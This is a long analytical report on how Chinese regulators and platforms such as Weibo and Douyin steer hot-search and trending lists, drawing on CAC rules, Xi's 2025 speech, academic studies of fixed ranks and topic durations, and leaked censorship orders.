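The State Council does not appear to have adopted the draft by early December 2026. 千龙网's December list of legal buzzwords includes the amended Cybersecurity Law and even the draft Anti-Cyberbullying Law, but no new Measures. On 5 December, 求是网's *健全网络生态治理长效机制* (2026), a commentary on the website of *Qiushi*, said that internet legislation still had gaps. Neither source rules out adoption, but the State Council normally announces new regulations publicly, so the Measures of 2000 presumably still apply.

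### Information about businesses

In June 2026 the CAC released a self-regulatory pact under which platforms promise to remove false and defamatory information about companies and entrepreneurs, and to tighten their oversight of trending topics and recommendation algorithms. According to MLex's *China pushes platforms to curb misinformation on businesses, entrepreneurs* (2026), platforms are also to restrict negative business content made with AI, act against bots, and stop independent accounts from earning money if they repeatedly publish negative material about companies.

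Companies do suffer from false stories, and some bloggers demand money to keep quiet. But the pact also encourages platforms to rely on a company's official statement when the facts are in dispute, which gives the accused party considerable influence over whether an accusation can trend. In 2020 the CAC punished Weibo for interfering with information about a scandal at Alibaba. Six years later, a platform that suppressed a similar story could cite the company's denial and a pact that the CAC itself released.

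A two-month Clear and Bright campaign launched in the same month targeted the "malicious hyping" of information about companies. It named four categories of problem. The first example in Sinocism's translation of the notice, *Notice on Launching the "Clear and Bright"* (2026), is hyping negative information when a company goes public, raises money, publishes its accounts or launches a product.

Extortionists choose these moments because a company is vulnerable, but this is also when investors and customers most need accurate information. Suppose a supplier posts genuine unpaid invoices a week before a phone maker sells shares to the public, and "phone maker owes suppliers" starts climbing the hot-search list. The notice targets material that infringes companies' rights, and genuine invoices may not infringe them. But the operator has to decide within minutes whether the invoices are genuine,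 and the phone maker's press office will probably answer the operator's questions faster than the supplier can prove its case.

The pact is a promise by companies, and the campaign notice creates no offence. To fine a platform over the invoices, an official would need to use other rules, such as those on defamation. Platforms have reason to comply anyway, because the same office supervises the rest of their content.

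For delivery, travel and shopping apps, the CAC took a more concrete approach and trialled a "negative list" of things algorithms should not do. By May 2026, 14 platforms had made 63 changes and 139 commitments, according to technonode's *China orders major tech platforms to tighten algorithm rules* (2026). Couriers can check at least one reported result, the end of most pay deductions for late deliveries, which is far easier to verify than whether a platform promotes "positive energy".

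### Xi's speech and the demand for clear standards

Xi gave his speech to the Politburo on 28 November 2025, at a study session on governing the online "ecosystem". The state news agency published a summary the next day. In the part translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, as *Strengthen the Long-Term Mechanism for Online Ecosystem Governance*, he calls for more guidance of platforms, independent accounts and MCNs, so that they will "consciously become spreaders of positive energy".

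*Qiushi*'s website published the full text of *使互联网成为思想引领、道德培育、文化传承的重要阵地* (Xi, 2026) on 30 November 2026. Xi calls for both guidance and "restraint", and for steps to regulate the use of algorithms and prevent the abuse of traffic. He does not explain what abuse of traffic means. Elsewhere he complains about online works that put traffic first, entertain excessively and all look alike, which is close to the regulators' complaint against Kuaishou in September 2025.

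He sums up the policy in three phrases: positive energy is the general requirement, keeping control is the hard truth, and using the internet well is the real skill. He also repeats an old warning that a Party that fails the test of the internet cannot stay in power for long. He argues for promoting good content because it leaves less room for bad content. This is more plausible on a hot-search list than in the rest of an app, because each approved topic on the list displaces another, while a feed continues for as long as the user scrolls.

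Xi then says that people need "clear and discernible" standards for good and poor online content, and that these must not be muddled. Operators might welcome such standards, because since 2020 they have had to work with open-ended lists of harmful information, and since 2022 with an undefined duty to spread positive energy. The CAC's limit of one topic per star shows that precise rules are possible.

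But he may have been demanding moral firmness from officials and editors, without promising precise rules. The sentence closes a passage on mainstream media and ends with a warning against failing to tell right from wrong. The July 2026 draft, published by the CAC more than seven months after the speech, supports this reading because its main test for harmful news is still whether somebody is "hyping" it.

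求是网's commentary repeats the demand for clear standards without supplying any. It is more direct about algorithms, saying that mainstream values should be embedded in algorithmic recommendation and content distribution so that the pursuit of traffic does not erode them. It also admits that fans still organise to push their idols up rankings, five years after the CAC banned celebrity charts, and that algorithms still strengthen information cocoons.

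*Qiushi* published the speech with an article by Zhuang Rongwen, who heads the CAC and the Party office that shares its staff, and is a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department. *PRC Net Censors Took Down 828 Million Items* (Cowhig, 2026) translates the article. Zhuang reports that from 2021 to 2025 the authorities ran more than 60 Clear and Bright campaigns, removed 828 million items of illegal and harmful information, and took action against 170 million accounts. He says these efforts effectively curbed unhealthy tendencies online.

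The figures average about one new campaign a month and 450,000 removed items a day. They measure only effort, because Zhuang does not compare them with the number of posts users published or with how much harmful material stayed online. His total also combines illegal and harmful information, although no general rule clearly required platforms to delete the harmful kind in those years. It excludes items that platforms moved down a list or kept out of a feed, so it does not show how often they used the methods that the rules on rankings call for.

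## What studies and leaked orders show about the lists

Official enforcement totals cover removed posts and closed accounts, so researchers studying how platforms rank topics have to record the lists themselves. The most detailed study found strong signs that Weibo held certain topics, many about international politics, at fixed ranks in 2020. Leaked orders show that officials have told platforms to keep particular subjects off hot-search lists. But no published record connects a specific order to a specific change on a list, and most of the data are older than the Algorithm Provisions.

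### Topics held at fixed ranks

Cui and Kertész recorded Weibo's list from 22 May to 29 September 2020 and based most of their analysis on the months after the June freeze. They removed all topics labelled as advertisements, which usually appeared at rank 3 or 6. They then renumbered the rest and kept the top 48 so that every snapshot had the same length.

They looked for intervention by measuring rank diversity, the number of different topics that occupy a given rank during a period. An invented example with two neighbouring ranks shows how it works.

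| Time | Rank 7 | Rank 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Topic A | Topic F |
| 10:05 | Topic B | Topic F |
| 10:10 | Topic C | Topic F |
| 10:15 | Topic A | Topic F |
| 10:20 | Topic D | Topic G |
| Rank diversity | 4 | 2 |

One such difference could easily be chance, but over two months chance differences should average out and leave a smooth curve. Few topics ever reach rank 1, so its diversity is low. Diversity should rise steadily further down the list, because small changes in popularity can make topics there swap places and new topics keep arriving.

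The number of topics that passed through each rank of Weibo's hot-search list mostly changed gradually from one rank to the next, but far fewer passed through ranks 8, 16, 28 and 33 than through the ranks just above and below them. Users' behaviour can hardly explain these differences, because a searcher has no reason to treat rank 33 differently from rank 32 or 34.

Rank 33 also stood out when topics left the list. A fading topic normally slides to the bottom before dropping off, but Cui and Kertész found 177 topics that disappeared directly from rank 33.

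### The ranking model

To test whether holding a topic in place would produce such drops, Cui and Kertész built a simple simulation. They started with a version without any intervention:

1. Create 500 topics, give each a random score between 0 and 1, and rank them by score.
2. Pick one topic at random and add 1 to its score.
3. Rank the topics again if the new score changes the order.
4. Repeat many times and calculate the rank diversity of the top 48.

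This produces a smooth curve. They then added an "anchor" at a chosen rank, A, protected by a barrier, δ, which is a number of extra points. What happens after each step now depends on where the selected topic stands:

- If it is above A, the ranks above A change as usual and the topic at A stays where it is.
- If it is at A, it moves up only if its new score beats that of the topic just above it by more than δ.
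- If it is below A, it can pass the anchor only if its new score beats that of the topic at A by more than δ. The topic at A then drops one rank. Otherwise, only the ranks below A change.

Suppose the anchor is at rank 3 and the barrier is 2 points. The top four topics are P with 10.4 points, Q with 8.3, R with 6.2 and S with 5.9. The model picks S, whose score rises to 6.9. In an ordinary ranking S would now overtake R, but to pass the anchor it needs more than 8.2. Its score rises to 7.9 the next time the model picks it and 8.9 the time after that, when it finally passes R and the order becomes P, S, Q, R. R therefore keeps rank 3 until the third pick of S instead of losing it at the first, and during that time no other topic can add to the diversity of rank 3.

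With anchors in place, the simulated curve had deep valleys much like those in the Weibo data, so holding topics at a few ranks is enough to produce the pattern. This does not prove that Weibo used this exact method. A company could get a similar valley by reserving rank 33 for one kind of news and changing the topic only a few times a day. Scores in the model also never fall, whereas real topics lose their audience within hours. The comparison covers only the shape of the curve, so it gives no estimate of how strong Weibo's barrier was.

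### What the held topics were about

Cui and Kertész sorted topics by hand into four groups: stars, social events, international news and others. "International" meant anything outside mainland China, so it included Hong Kong and Taiwan. They then compared topics that had stayed for more than two hours at one of the four suspicious ranks with long-staying topics at six ordinary ranks (5, 12, 21, 25, 30 and 37).

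International topics made up a much larger share at ranks 8, 28 and 33 than at the ordinary ranks. Social topics, such as accidents, crimes and natural disasters, made up a larger share at ranks 8, 16 and 28.

The difference was greatest among the 177 topics that left the list from rank 33, of which 138 (78%) were international. For comparison, Cui and Kertész drew six random samples of 100 topics from the whole list, one for each typical path that topics took, and only 8 to 12 topics in each sample were international.

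The 177 topics read much like a state news agency's headlines. About 20 begin with the words "Foreign Ministry", including the ministry's responses to Britain's suspension of an extradition treaty with Hong Kong and to Canada's treatment of the Huawei executive Meng Wanzhou. Several report American failures, such as Donald Trump's admission that he had played down the coronavirus. Most of the domestic topics concern regulations, appointments or official investigations, though a few are unusual, such as the kidnapping of 17 yaks.

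### Advertisements, news pins and other explanations

Labelled advertisements cannot explain the pattern, because Cui and Kertész had removed them. Renumbering the remaining topics is also unlikely to have created false drops. If Weibo had held a topic at rank 35 on the screen, it would have appeared at 33 in the cleaned data when two advertisements were showing and at 34 when one was, so the drop would have spread over neighbouring ranks. Instead, it was concentrated at single ranks, which suggests that either the number of advertisements hardly changed or Weibo fixed these positions before inserting the advertisements.

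Some topics on the list appear to be unlabelled advertising. Most topics entered at around rank 45, but some appeared suddenly at a high rank and vanished soon afterwards. These were mostly about celebrities, games and television programmes, such as a billiards lesson by the player Pan Xiaoting or the champions of a mobile game. Weibo may have sold the places, or an agency may have directed many fans to search at the same moment. In an earlier paper, *"Born in Rome" or "Sleeping Beauty"* (2022), Cui and Kertész also note that hot topics can come from manipulation by companies and organisations as well as from real events. Advertising is unlikely to explain why a Foreign Ministry statement spent two hours at rank 33, however, because an advertiser would have little reason to pay for that.

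Pinned news fits the held topics better. An editor who wanted serious news on a list full of topics about actors could reserve a few places for it, about ten ranks apart. The Ecosystem Provisions encouraged platforms to show official content on ranking lists but did not require it, so Weibo might have reserved the places to please the regulator, to follow a direct instruction, or because its editors thought users should see some foreign news.

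It is also unclear whether being held in place helped or hurt a topic. An anchor stops a topic from falling, but in the model it also makes rising harder. Britain's suspension of the extradition treaty was major news and might have climbed into the top ten without intervention. With the topic at rank 33, Weibo could show that it had not hidden the subject while keeping it well below the first screen. The recorded data include the heat score shown beside each topic, so a researcher could compare the held topics' scores with their ranks. Scores too low for the rank would point to promotion, and scores too high would point to demotion. This test would fail if Weibo had also adjusted the displayed scores.

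Cui and Kertész say their method cannot identify who intervened. Bots or paid commenters could also distort a ranking, but keeping a topic at exactly rank 28 would be very hard for them, so the company is the most likely source. The researchers offer only guesses about its motives, including the official push for positive content and commercial influence.

### How long topics stay on the list

Another way to look for steering is to measure how long different kinds of topics last. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Making of Trending Topics on a Digital Platform*, studied 2,386 topics that trended on Weibo between 1 and 31 January 2022. Half left the list within 6.28 hours. The average was higher, at 8.29 hours, because a minority stayed much longer.

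They used event history analysis, which researchers also apply to how long patients survive or people stay unemployed. Its main advantage is that it can use cases that have not yet ended. Suppose a study follows five topics. Four leave the list after 2, 4, 6 and 9 hours, and the fifth is still there when the recording stops after 10 hours. Leaving out the fifth topic, or treating it as if it ended at 10 hours, would make topics look shorter-lived than they are.

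The method instead calculates, each time a topic leaves, what share of the remaining topics survived that moment, and multiplies these shares:

- After 2 hours, 4 of 5 topics remain: 0.80
- After 4 hours, 3 of those 4 remain: 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60
- After 6 hours, 2 of those 3 remain: 0.60 × 0.67 = 0.40

The estimate falls below one half at 6 hours, so the median is 6 hours. Dropping the unfinished topic would have lowered the median to 5 hours.

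To compare kinds of topics, researchers usually model the hazard, which is the rate at which topics leave at a given moment among those still on the list. A common form is:

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Here h₀(t) is the baseline hazard at time t, each x describes a feature of the topic (for example, 1 if it is political and 0 if it is not), and each b shows how that feature changes the hazard. A negative b means topics with the feature last longer. In an invented example where the hazard is 10% an hour for entertainment topics and 7% for political ones, the median topic would last about 7 hours for entertainment and 10 for politics.

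*Event history analysis of the duration of online public opinions* (2022), a Chinese study that applied these techniques to ten years of health emergencies, found that public discussion of an emergency lasted a median of 19 days. Public discussion of a subject can therefore continue long after any single topic about it has dropped off Weibo's list.

Liu and colleagues found that political topics tended to last longer than those about social events, daily life and moods, or fashion and entertainment. Topics driven by outside events or media coverage also lasted longer than ones that spread virally on the site. Calls to action and expressions of opinion did not last as long as informational and emotional topics.

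The finding on media coverage comes closest to an estimate of official media's influence, but it combines the effect of coverage with that of the events themselves. An earthquake, for example, would keep a topic on the list even if no newspaper reported it. The category also groups Xinhua with commercial news sites. The effect is consistent with Weibo favouring news organisations, but also with reporters continuing to publish updates that people wanted to read.

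Several things could also explain why political topics stayed on the list longer. Weibo may have held them in place, as it seems to have done in 2020. Cui and Kertész noticed that political topics moved up and down less than others, which would fit. Another possible explanation is Weibo's working hours. In 2020 the company added almost no new topics between midnight and 7 a.m., so little displaced the old ones. Topics that first appeared after about 3 p.m. tended either to leave the same day or to stay until after 7 the next morning. If this was still true in January 2022, a topic that arrived at 11 p.m. could have stayed seven or more hours longer because of its timing alone. State television broadcasts its main news programme at 7 p.m., so political topics might have benefited more than most.

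The CAC's rule of one topic per star, published only weeks before on 23 November 2021, may also have shortened the lives of entertainment topics. If a singer releases a song in the morning and gives an interview in the afternoon, a platform that follows the rule has to remove the first topic to make room for the second. Topics could therefore be shorter-lived even if the public's interest in the singer had not changed. A comparison with January 2021 would help to show whether this happened.

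A single month is a narrow basis for general conclusions. In January 2022, official news also had an unusually popular subject, the Beijing Winter Olympics, which began the following month.

### Official accounts among Douyin's trending videos

Each trending video on Douyin comes from an identifiable account, so it directly shows whose posts people see, unlike Weibo's list, which ranks topics. Yingdan Lu and Jennifer Pan collected trending videos for *The Pervasive Presence of Chinese Government Content on Douyin Trending Videos* (2022) and found that accounts affiliated with the government or the Party had produced a large share of them.

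Most of these videos told stories unrelated to the Party, its policies or politics, so they would not count as propaganda in the usual sense. They were short and bright, and their style was closer to that of celebrities and ordinary users than to that of official media. A typical example might be a police department's clip of an officer rescuing a dog. Such a clip would closely fit the idea of "positive energy", and a platform could promote it without annoying its users.

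The share of trending videos that come from official accounts cannot measure how much Douyin favours those accounts. Local governments run thousands of accounts and train their staff to make videos that people want to watch. If official accounts upload 30% of all short clips about rescues and produce 30% of the trending ones, the algorithm may be ranking their clips the same way as everyone else's. To detect special treatment, researchers would have to compare official and private videos that users had watched, liked and shared equally in the first hours after upload, and see which ones Douyin then showed to more people, but only the company has all of those figures.

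### Censored searches

Hot-search lists depend on searches, so search censorship can affect them indirectly. *Missing Links* (2023), a study by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, compared eight services available in China, including Weibo, Douyin, Baidu and Microsoft's Bing. It found more than 60,000 different rules for hiding search results.

The researchers searched for long pieces of text and checked whether results were missing. If so, they removed parts of the text and searched again until they found the smallest combination of words that caused the censorship. This is more reliable than trying single words, because a rule may apply only when a politician's name appears together with another word, such as "villa". They also distinguished searches that returned nothing from those that returned results only from approved sources.

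Weibo's published heat formula multiplies everything else by the interaction rate on the search results page. If a search returns an empty page, nobody can interact with it, and the topic's score falls to zero however many people search for it. If the search returns only posts by state media, the topic can still rise, but users who tap on it will find the official version of the story. A platform could therefore keep a subject off the list, or control what people read about it, without changing the ranking directly.

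That is an inference from the formula, since the Citizen Lab measured searches, not hot-search lists. Baidu had more rules than Bing, but Bing's political rules were broader and affected more results. These differences are some evidence that the companies did not simply install a list from the government, which would have made their rules much more alike.

### Leaked orders about hot-search lists

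China Digital Times, a website based in California, collects and translates leaked orders from propaganda and internet officials. Some of the orders mention hot-search lists directly.

An order that China Digital Times dates to 9 January 2020 limited how platforms could promote the news that Wang Zhimin would become deputy head of a Party history institute. Beijing had just replaced him as head of its liaison office in Hong Kong during the protests there. The order told platforms not to announce the appointment in pop-up windows, place it on front pages or open topics about it, and added "do not list as a hot search". It did not ban the news itself.

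Four weeks later, the Wuhan doctor Li Wenliang died. Police had reprimanded him for warning colleagues about the coronavirus. According to China Digital Times' *Minitrue Diary, February 6, 2020*, officials told sites to use only standard sources, avoid pop-up alerts and "gradually withdraw the topic from Hot Search lists".

Both orders cover front pages, pop-up windows and hot searches, which are among the places the Ecosystem Provisions call key positions. They date from shortly before those rules took effect in March 2020, so officials were already controlling prominence in this way. The orders also go beyond what the rules would later say. The appointment of a Party official is neither illegal nor harmful, and state media report such news every day. A platform following only the published rules would have had no reason to keep it off the list.

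The word "gradually" in the order on Li Wenliang is just as important. If his name had disappeared from first place within a minute, millions of grieving users would have noticed. When a topic loses a few ranks every 15 minutes, it looks as if people are losing interest, both to users and in a study of how long topics last.

A separate leak corroborates this order. *Leaked Documents Show How China's Army of Paid Internet Trolls Helped Censor the Coronavirus*, published by ProPublica, draws on more than 3,200 directives and 1,800 memos and other files from the CAC's office in Hangzhou. One instruction in these files told social platforms to gradually remove Li's name from their trending pages. Two leaks with the same unusual instruction are better evidence than one, although both may come from a single original text.

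The orders on Wang and Li both limit a topic's visibility. Leaked orders may underrepresent promotion, since an order to play down a doctor's death is more shocking than one to feature a speech. Platforms also have less need for secret orders to promote a speech, because state media publish it openly and platforms are already supposed to spread such content under the rules.

### The LeTV archive

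In June 2026 China Digital Times published a much larger collection of 718 orders to the video platform LeTV. Radio Free Asia reported on it on 24 June in *乐视流出档案披露中国网络审查细节* (2026), and Human Rights in China also names China Digital Times as the publisher in its July digital rights report (HRIC, 2026).

The orders date from 2 March 2017 to 10 March 2020 and average about two every three days. Because they come from one company over three years, they show routine work better than a handful of orders on famous scandals would.

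Much of that work was reporting. LeTV had to count items it took down after they appeared online ("deleted") separately from items it blocked before publication ("filtered"). Some orders required totals for set periods, with samples, screenshots and information about who had posted the items. Reports on material about Xi Jinping followed a fairly fixed form, with categories such as his relatives, personnel changes, veiled references in discussions of current events, and reposted foreign articles. An order of 1 January 2019 required LeTV to report how many items it had deleted or filtered for telling people in Xinjiang how to get around the national firewall.

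Other orders dealt with the Hong Kong protests, early information about the coronavirus, Li Wenliang and the tax case of the actress Fan Bingbing. Fan's case shows that celebrity stories could be subject to official orders well before the CAC's campaign against fan clubs.

Radio Free Asia and HRIC quote no order from this archive about hot-search lists. That is weak evidence about other platforms, because LeTV was a video site and had nothing with the public role of Weibo's list, so officials had less reason to discuss rankings with it. The archive is more useful for showing how companies carry out orders. Li Xiaohong, a former employee of a Chinese internet platform, told Radio Free Asia that companies turn official demands into keywords, standards for human reviewers or special clean-up tasks.

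China Digital Times published several orders from September 2021 with a similar structure, in which a "directive" is followed by "censorship standards". One directive forbade reporting on a lawsuit by a woman known as Xianzi against the television host Zhu Jun. The standard below it excluded all content on the case. The layout suggests, but does not prove, that a platform's own staff wrote the standards, in which case they broadened the ban themselves.

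### How far the leaks can be trusted

No published account describes a technical check of the LeTV files, such as examining their metadata, or confirmation by the company. Their credibility therefore rests mainly on the publisher's record and their consistency with other evidence. China Digital Times says the orders complement two other sets of LeTV files, a list of sensitive words from 2017 and a record of videos removed in 2015 and 2016. A forger would have had to keep hundreds of orders consistent with both sets.

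China Digital Times says in the standing note to its *Minitrue* series that its staff usually check leaked orders against Chinese official media to see whether anybody carried them out. It warns that officials sometimes give orders by word of mouth, so the wording may not be exact, and that the date may be that of the leak, not the order.

*With a Constant Stream of Media Directives, China's Leaders Micromanage the News*, a Freedom House article reposted by the Independent Chinese PEN Center, agrees that outsiders can do little to verify the leaks beyond what the site does itself, but says the leaks often match changes in news coverage. Such a match is good evidence for an order to use only Xinhua's report, because dozens of sites then publish the same text. It is weaker evidence for an order to keep something off a hot-search list. If Wang Zhimin's appointment as deputy head of a history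 institute did not trend, the order may have worked, or few people may have searched for it.

### How old the evidence is

Most of the evidence comes from before the rules that now govern rankings.

| Evidence | Period covered | Rules at the time |
|---|---|---|
| LeTV orders | March 2017 to March 2020 | Almost entirely before the Ecosystem Provisions |
| Orders on Wang Zhimin and Li Wenliang | January and February 2020 | Shortly before the Ecosystem Provisions took effect |
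| Cui and Kertész | May to September 2020 | Ecosystem Provisions in force, with promotion on lists still voluntary |
| Liu and colleagues | January 2022 | Celebrity limits in place; Algorithm Provisions published but not yet in force |

Weibo has also changed the list since 2020. For example, Cui and Kertész mention that it created a separate list for entertainment and celebrities. The four fixed ranks may no longer exist. Weibo's 2024 scheme to give labelled media content extra weight could achieve the same result through the score, without causing a drop in rank diversity that researchers could detect.

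There appears to be no published audit comparing the lists before and after the penalties of September 2025, although the penalties would make a good test. Regulators objected to celebrity trivia in high positions on Weibo, so a researcher could measure how much of the time such topics were in the top ten in August and again in October. The better measure for Kuaishou would be how many of these topics appeared on the list at once, because regulators objected to clusters of them there.

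The clean-up after the actor Yu Menglong's death and the start of the campaign against negative emotion fell in the same month as the penalties. Any of the three could cause a fall in celebrity topics, so the researcher would also need figures for the same weeks of 2024. A topic missing from Weibo's main list might also have moved to the entertainment list.

### State orders and company choices

Even a complete record of every rank at every minute would not show why a topic's rank changed. A topic about a factory fire might drop from rank 4 to rank 30 because a cyberspace office ordered it, because an editor expected such an order, because the factory's owner advertises on the site, or because a football match had started.

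Weibo's reviewers could not necessarily tell whether an instruction to delete a post came from the state or from the company. *The business of censorship* (2016), a Committee to Protect Journalists report on leaked Weibo logs, describes how orders reached the staff. A government relations specialist at Sina, Weibo's parent company, received them from various agencies through messaging apps and passed them to managers in the censorship department, who wrote instructions for their employees. A former employee said the original orders were "usually clear, direct and urgent", but the logs contain only the managers' version.

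Companies have their own reasons to adjust the list. Research cited by Cui and Kertész found that Weibo's editors helped choose trending topics to keep users engaged, and that the site encouraged online arguments because they attracted more people. An editor with this aim would want a controversial topic to rise until it risked trouble with officials, and then disappear. An outside observer who saw the topic climb quickly and vanish might wrongly conclude that officials had intervened at that moment.

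It is similarly unclear whether Weibo demoted the 2020 Alibaba scandal to protect a shareholder or to follow the new rules on gossip.

Comparing platforms would help show whether a topic was removed under orders. If it disappears from the lists of Weibo, Douyin and Zhihu within the same ten minutes, a common order is the most likely cause, because three rival companies would rarely drop a story at the same time on their own. If it disappears only from Weibo, the company's own decision becomes more plausible. This method would miss orders sent to a single platform, and it could lead researchers to infer an order when editors were all following the same state media. It would work best alongside leaked orders with exact times, such as those from September 2021, which China Digital Times published with the hour and minute.

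The ranking logs that platforms have had to keep since the 2024–2025 campaign give officials better evidence than studies or leaked orders do. If the logs also recorded who made each change and why, officials could distinguish most government orders from most company decisions. The CAC's checklist does not clearly require that information, and the inspectors who read the logs work for the same offices that send the orders.

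## The dispute over what the rules do to news and entertainment

People who argue about hot-search lists are often arguing about different things. Some want to stop companies and fan clubs from buying places, some want fewer topics about celebrities and private quarrels, and others disagree about whether the state should choose what a list promotes. Each measure changes a list differently, so a person could reasonably support a ban on bought rankings, tolerate gossip and object to the positive-energy slot. But official commentators tend to treat all of this as one problem that firmer control of platforms would solve, while many critics abroad treat it all as censorship.

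### One quarrel fills half the top ten

In late August 2026, a private dispute spread across the main hot-search lists within hours. It took more than half of the top ten places on one list, and people kept digging up intimate details that became new topics. Yu Xinping's commentary for *People's Daily Online*, *热搜被“包场”，平台岂能唯流量是图* (2026), used the episode to make the official case for steering, but did not name the people involved.

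Yu accepts that users have a right to follow gossip and argue about it, but criticizes the platforms, which in Yu's view must check what goes on a list and must not hype a story for traffic. Yu calls public attention "a public resource" and argues that hyped stories draw it away from disaster relief, everyday hardship and public safety, so platforms cannot excuse themselves by saying that users like such stories. Yu also cites the Ecosystem Provisions on hyped affairs and scandals.

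The argument is fairly strong for a ranked list, because six topics about one quarrel take up six places and tell readers little more than one topic would. But Yu gives no figures showing that disaster news lost readers. Someone who reads about a quarrel can also read about a flood, and Weibo counted 198 topics on the Gyirong mudslide in the same month.

Even if attention is a shared resource, somebody still has to decide how to share it. Suppose that six of the top ten topics on a hot-search list concern one quarrel, at ranks 1, 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. The other four are the cup final (3), typhoon relief (6), a new film (8) and exam dates (10). Ranks 11 to 15 are, in order, a singer's tour, a game launch that an agency has pushed up with fake clicks, a television finale, food poisoning at a school and an actor's holiday.

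| Measure | Top ten afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | Quarrel (six topics), cup final, typhoon relief, film, exam dates |
| Remove fake clicks | The same, because the game launch was only twelfth |
| Allow one topic per quarrel | Quarrel, cup final, typhoon relief, film, exam dates, singer's tour, game launch, television finale, food poisoning, actor's holiday |
| Reserve the top three places for official stories | Three official stories, quarrel (five topics), cup final, typhoon relief |

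Limiting repetition addresses Yu's complaint best. It moves the typhoon relief story from sixth to third and adds the food poisoning story, although the other four places it frees go to entertainment and a disguised advertisement. Reserving places for official stories leaves half the list to stories about the quarrel and removes the one about exam dates.

### Keeping buyers out

Almost nobody defends secretly selling places on a list that is supposed to show what interests the public. The Chinese scholars Wu Feng and Wang Bo (吴锋 and 王博) argue that the practice persists because four problems reinforce one another: outsiders cannot see how platforms rank topics, platforms make money from attention, people who can pay take over the public agenda, and regulators act late.

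Part of Wu and Wang's argument is about fake traffic. A platform has to define a "real user" and "normal interaction" before its formula can count anything. Wu and Wang suspect that platforms apply these definitions strictly to traffic that hurts them and loosely to traffic that brings in money. They have no internal data to prove this, and outsiders cannot disprove it because platforms publish their general principles but not their logs.

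Their evidence that a trade exists is better, though uneven. They describe a group in Xinxiang, Henan province, that police broke up in 2024. It controlled more than 6,000 virtual phones and could produce several hundred thousand fake reposts, comments and likes a day. They also say that holding a high place costs more than 100,000 yuan a day, but the article they cite is from 2021. They say Beijing's market regulator caught a firm selling Weibo rankings in July 2023, but they cite a newspaper report from the month before, whose headline concerns a court award.

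Wu and Wang want platforms to mark every entry that involves a commercial interest, including exchanges of favours as well as cash. Hidden deals would bring the highest fines under advertising and competition law, and tax officials would check the companies involved. Platforms would also keep records on agencies and restrict repeat offenders in stages. These measures would help readers recognise advertising, but platforms can't label deals they don't know about, such as those of agencies that secretly direct fake accounts.

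Their most ambitious proposal is a licence for ranking information. At present a platform can create a hot-search list much as it creates any other feature. Wu and Wang would make it a business that needs state permission, like news or finance, with these conditions:

- a report on social responsibility and security risks
- written rules on the ethics of the algorithm
- enough reviewers for the platform's size
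- a named chief editor, registered with the cyberspace authority, who answers for the list
- an expiry date, with renewal depending on the platform's yearly record

Licensing hot-search lists would give regulators a clear legal basis for closing them, and companies that could lose their lists would have more reason to look for fake traffic. But regulators already froze Weibo's list in 2018 and 2020 without a licensing system. Licensing would also give regulators leverage over everything else on the lists. A platform whose licence was soon due for renewal would probably be careful with a story about a local official, even if the story's traffic was genuine.

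Wu and Wang acknowledge some of these difficulties. They ask where intervention should stop, whether regulators can keep up with the technology, and what to do about platforms that comply with the wording of the rules but evade their purpose.

In *Xi Jinping*, an article for the advocacy magazine *Bitter Winter*, Hu (2025) raises a different objection to attacks on commercial traffic. In a November 2025 speech, Xi called for cutting off the "interest chains" behind online disorder, and Hu reads this as a plan to remove the income that independent voices depend on. The risk is real where officials can punish an agency for "maliciously" collecting negative information. It is much smaller for a rule that only requires labels on paid topics, since a blogger can comply and still earn money from advertising.

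### Gossip and the news inside it

The best argument for limiting gossip is that it can lead to online abuse of the people it is about. *Social Media Trending Topics Manipulation and Cyber Violence Prevention Strategies* (Gan and Wan, 2024) describes six ways hot-search topics contribute to such abuse.

| Type of topic | How it feeds abuse | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Naming | Shows only a name, so curious users go looking for private details | An entertainment blogger's posts about a private individual in 2020 |
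| Rumour | Spreads false or unchecked claims | A false report that rescuers had suspended the search for a missing girl |
| Guiding | Hints in its wording that somebody is at fault | "Father of Missing Shanghai Girl Criticized for Being Careless" |
| Detail | Draws attention to a side issue | Sales figures from a bereaved mother's livestream |
| Scapegoating | Puts the blame on one person | A contestant's supposed cowardice in not standing up at once |
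| Suspicion | Keeps an accusation alive with words like "suspected" | Hostile comments that continued long after a man had answered the claims |

A four-year-old girl disappeared from a Shanghai beach in October 2023. Gan and Wan accuse Weibo of creating a topic about her father. A media outlet published a false report about the search, and Shanghai's cyberspace office publicly criticised the outlet.

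These cases show that abuse gathered around trending topics, but Gan and Wan do not compare them with similar stories that never trended, so we can't tell from them how much abuse the list added. The cases are more useful for choosing a remedy. The girl's father was not a celebrity, so the CAC's limit of one topic per star would not have protected him. A rule against naming private people, or against titles that assign blame before the facts are established, would have helped more.

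Gan and Wan also warn against giving platforms unlimited responsibility. They report that platforms lack clear, unified standards for abusive speech, ban the wrong accounts and leave them suspended for long periods. They want regulators to define abuse more precisely and tolerate some mistakes by platforms.

A stricter limit would have another drawback, because gossip sometimes leads to news. *互联网平台热搜价值研究报告* (2026), a study of hot-search lists by the consultancy iResearch, gives the example of the actor Wang Xing, who disappeared near the border between Thailand and Myanmar in January 2025. His girlfriend appealed for help on Weibo, more than 20 well-known people took up the case, and it produced over 150 topics. Rescuers freed him within days, and many people learned how criminal gangs lure workers into scam compounds. iResearch credits the publicity with speeding up his rescue, which is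 plausible, though nobody knows what the police would have done without it.

The other example is a quarrel in September 2025 between Luo Yonghao, an entrepreneur and internet personality, and the restaurant chain Xibei. Luo complained about its food, the company denied using pre-made dishes, and its founder threatened to sue. The argument produced more than 250 topics. Users were soon debating what counts as a pre-made dish and whether restaurants should have to tell customers about them.

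A platform would now have reason to keep the Xibei quarrel off its list. In *热搜不应成为伤企冷箭*, a supportive commentary for *Zhejiang Daily*, Gao Lu (2026) explains that the June 2026 pact on business information bars lists from showing entrepreneurs' "wars of words", their private lives or unverified negative stories about companies. Gao points to a well-known company that had to produce marriage and birth certificates to answer rumours, and asks people to judge firms by their operations, products and contribution to society. That case is a good reason to keep executives' marriages off the lists. But the Xibei quarrel was about a product, and Luo's claim was unverified at the start. Applied literally, the pact would have kept the topic off the list just when customers began to ask useful questions.

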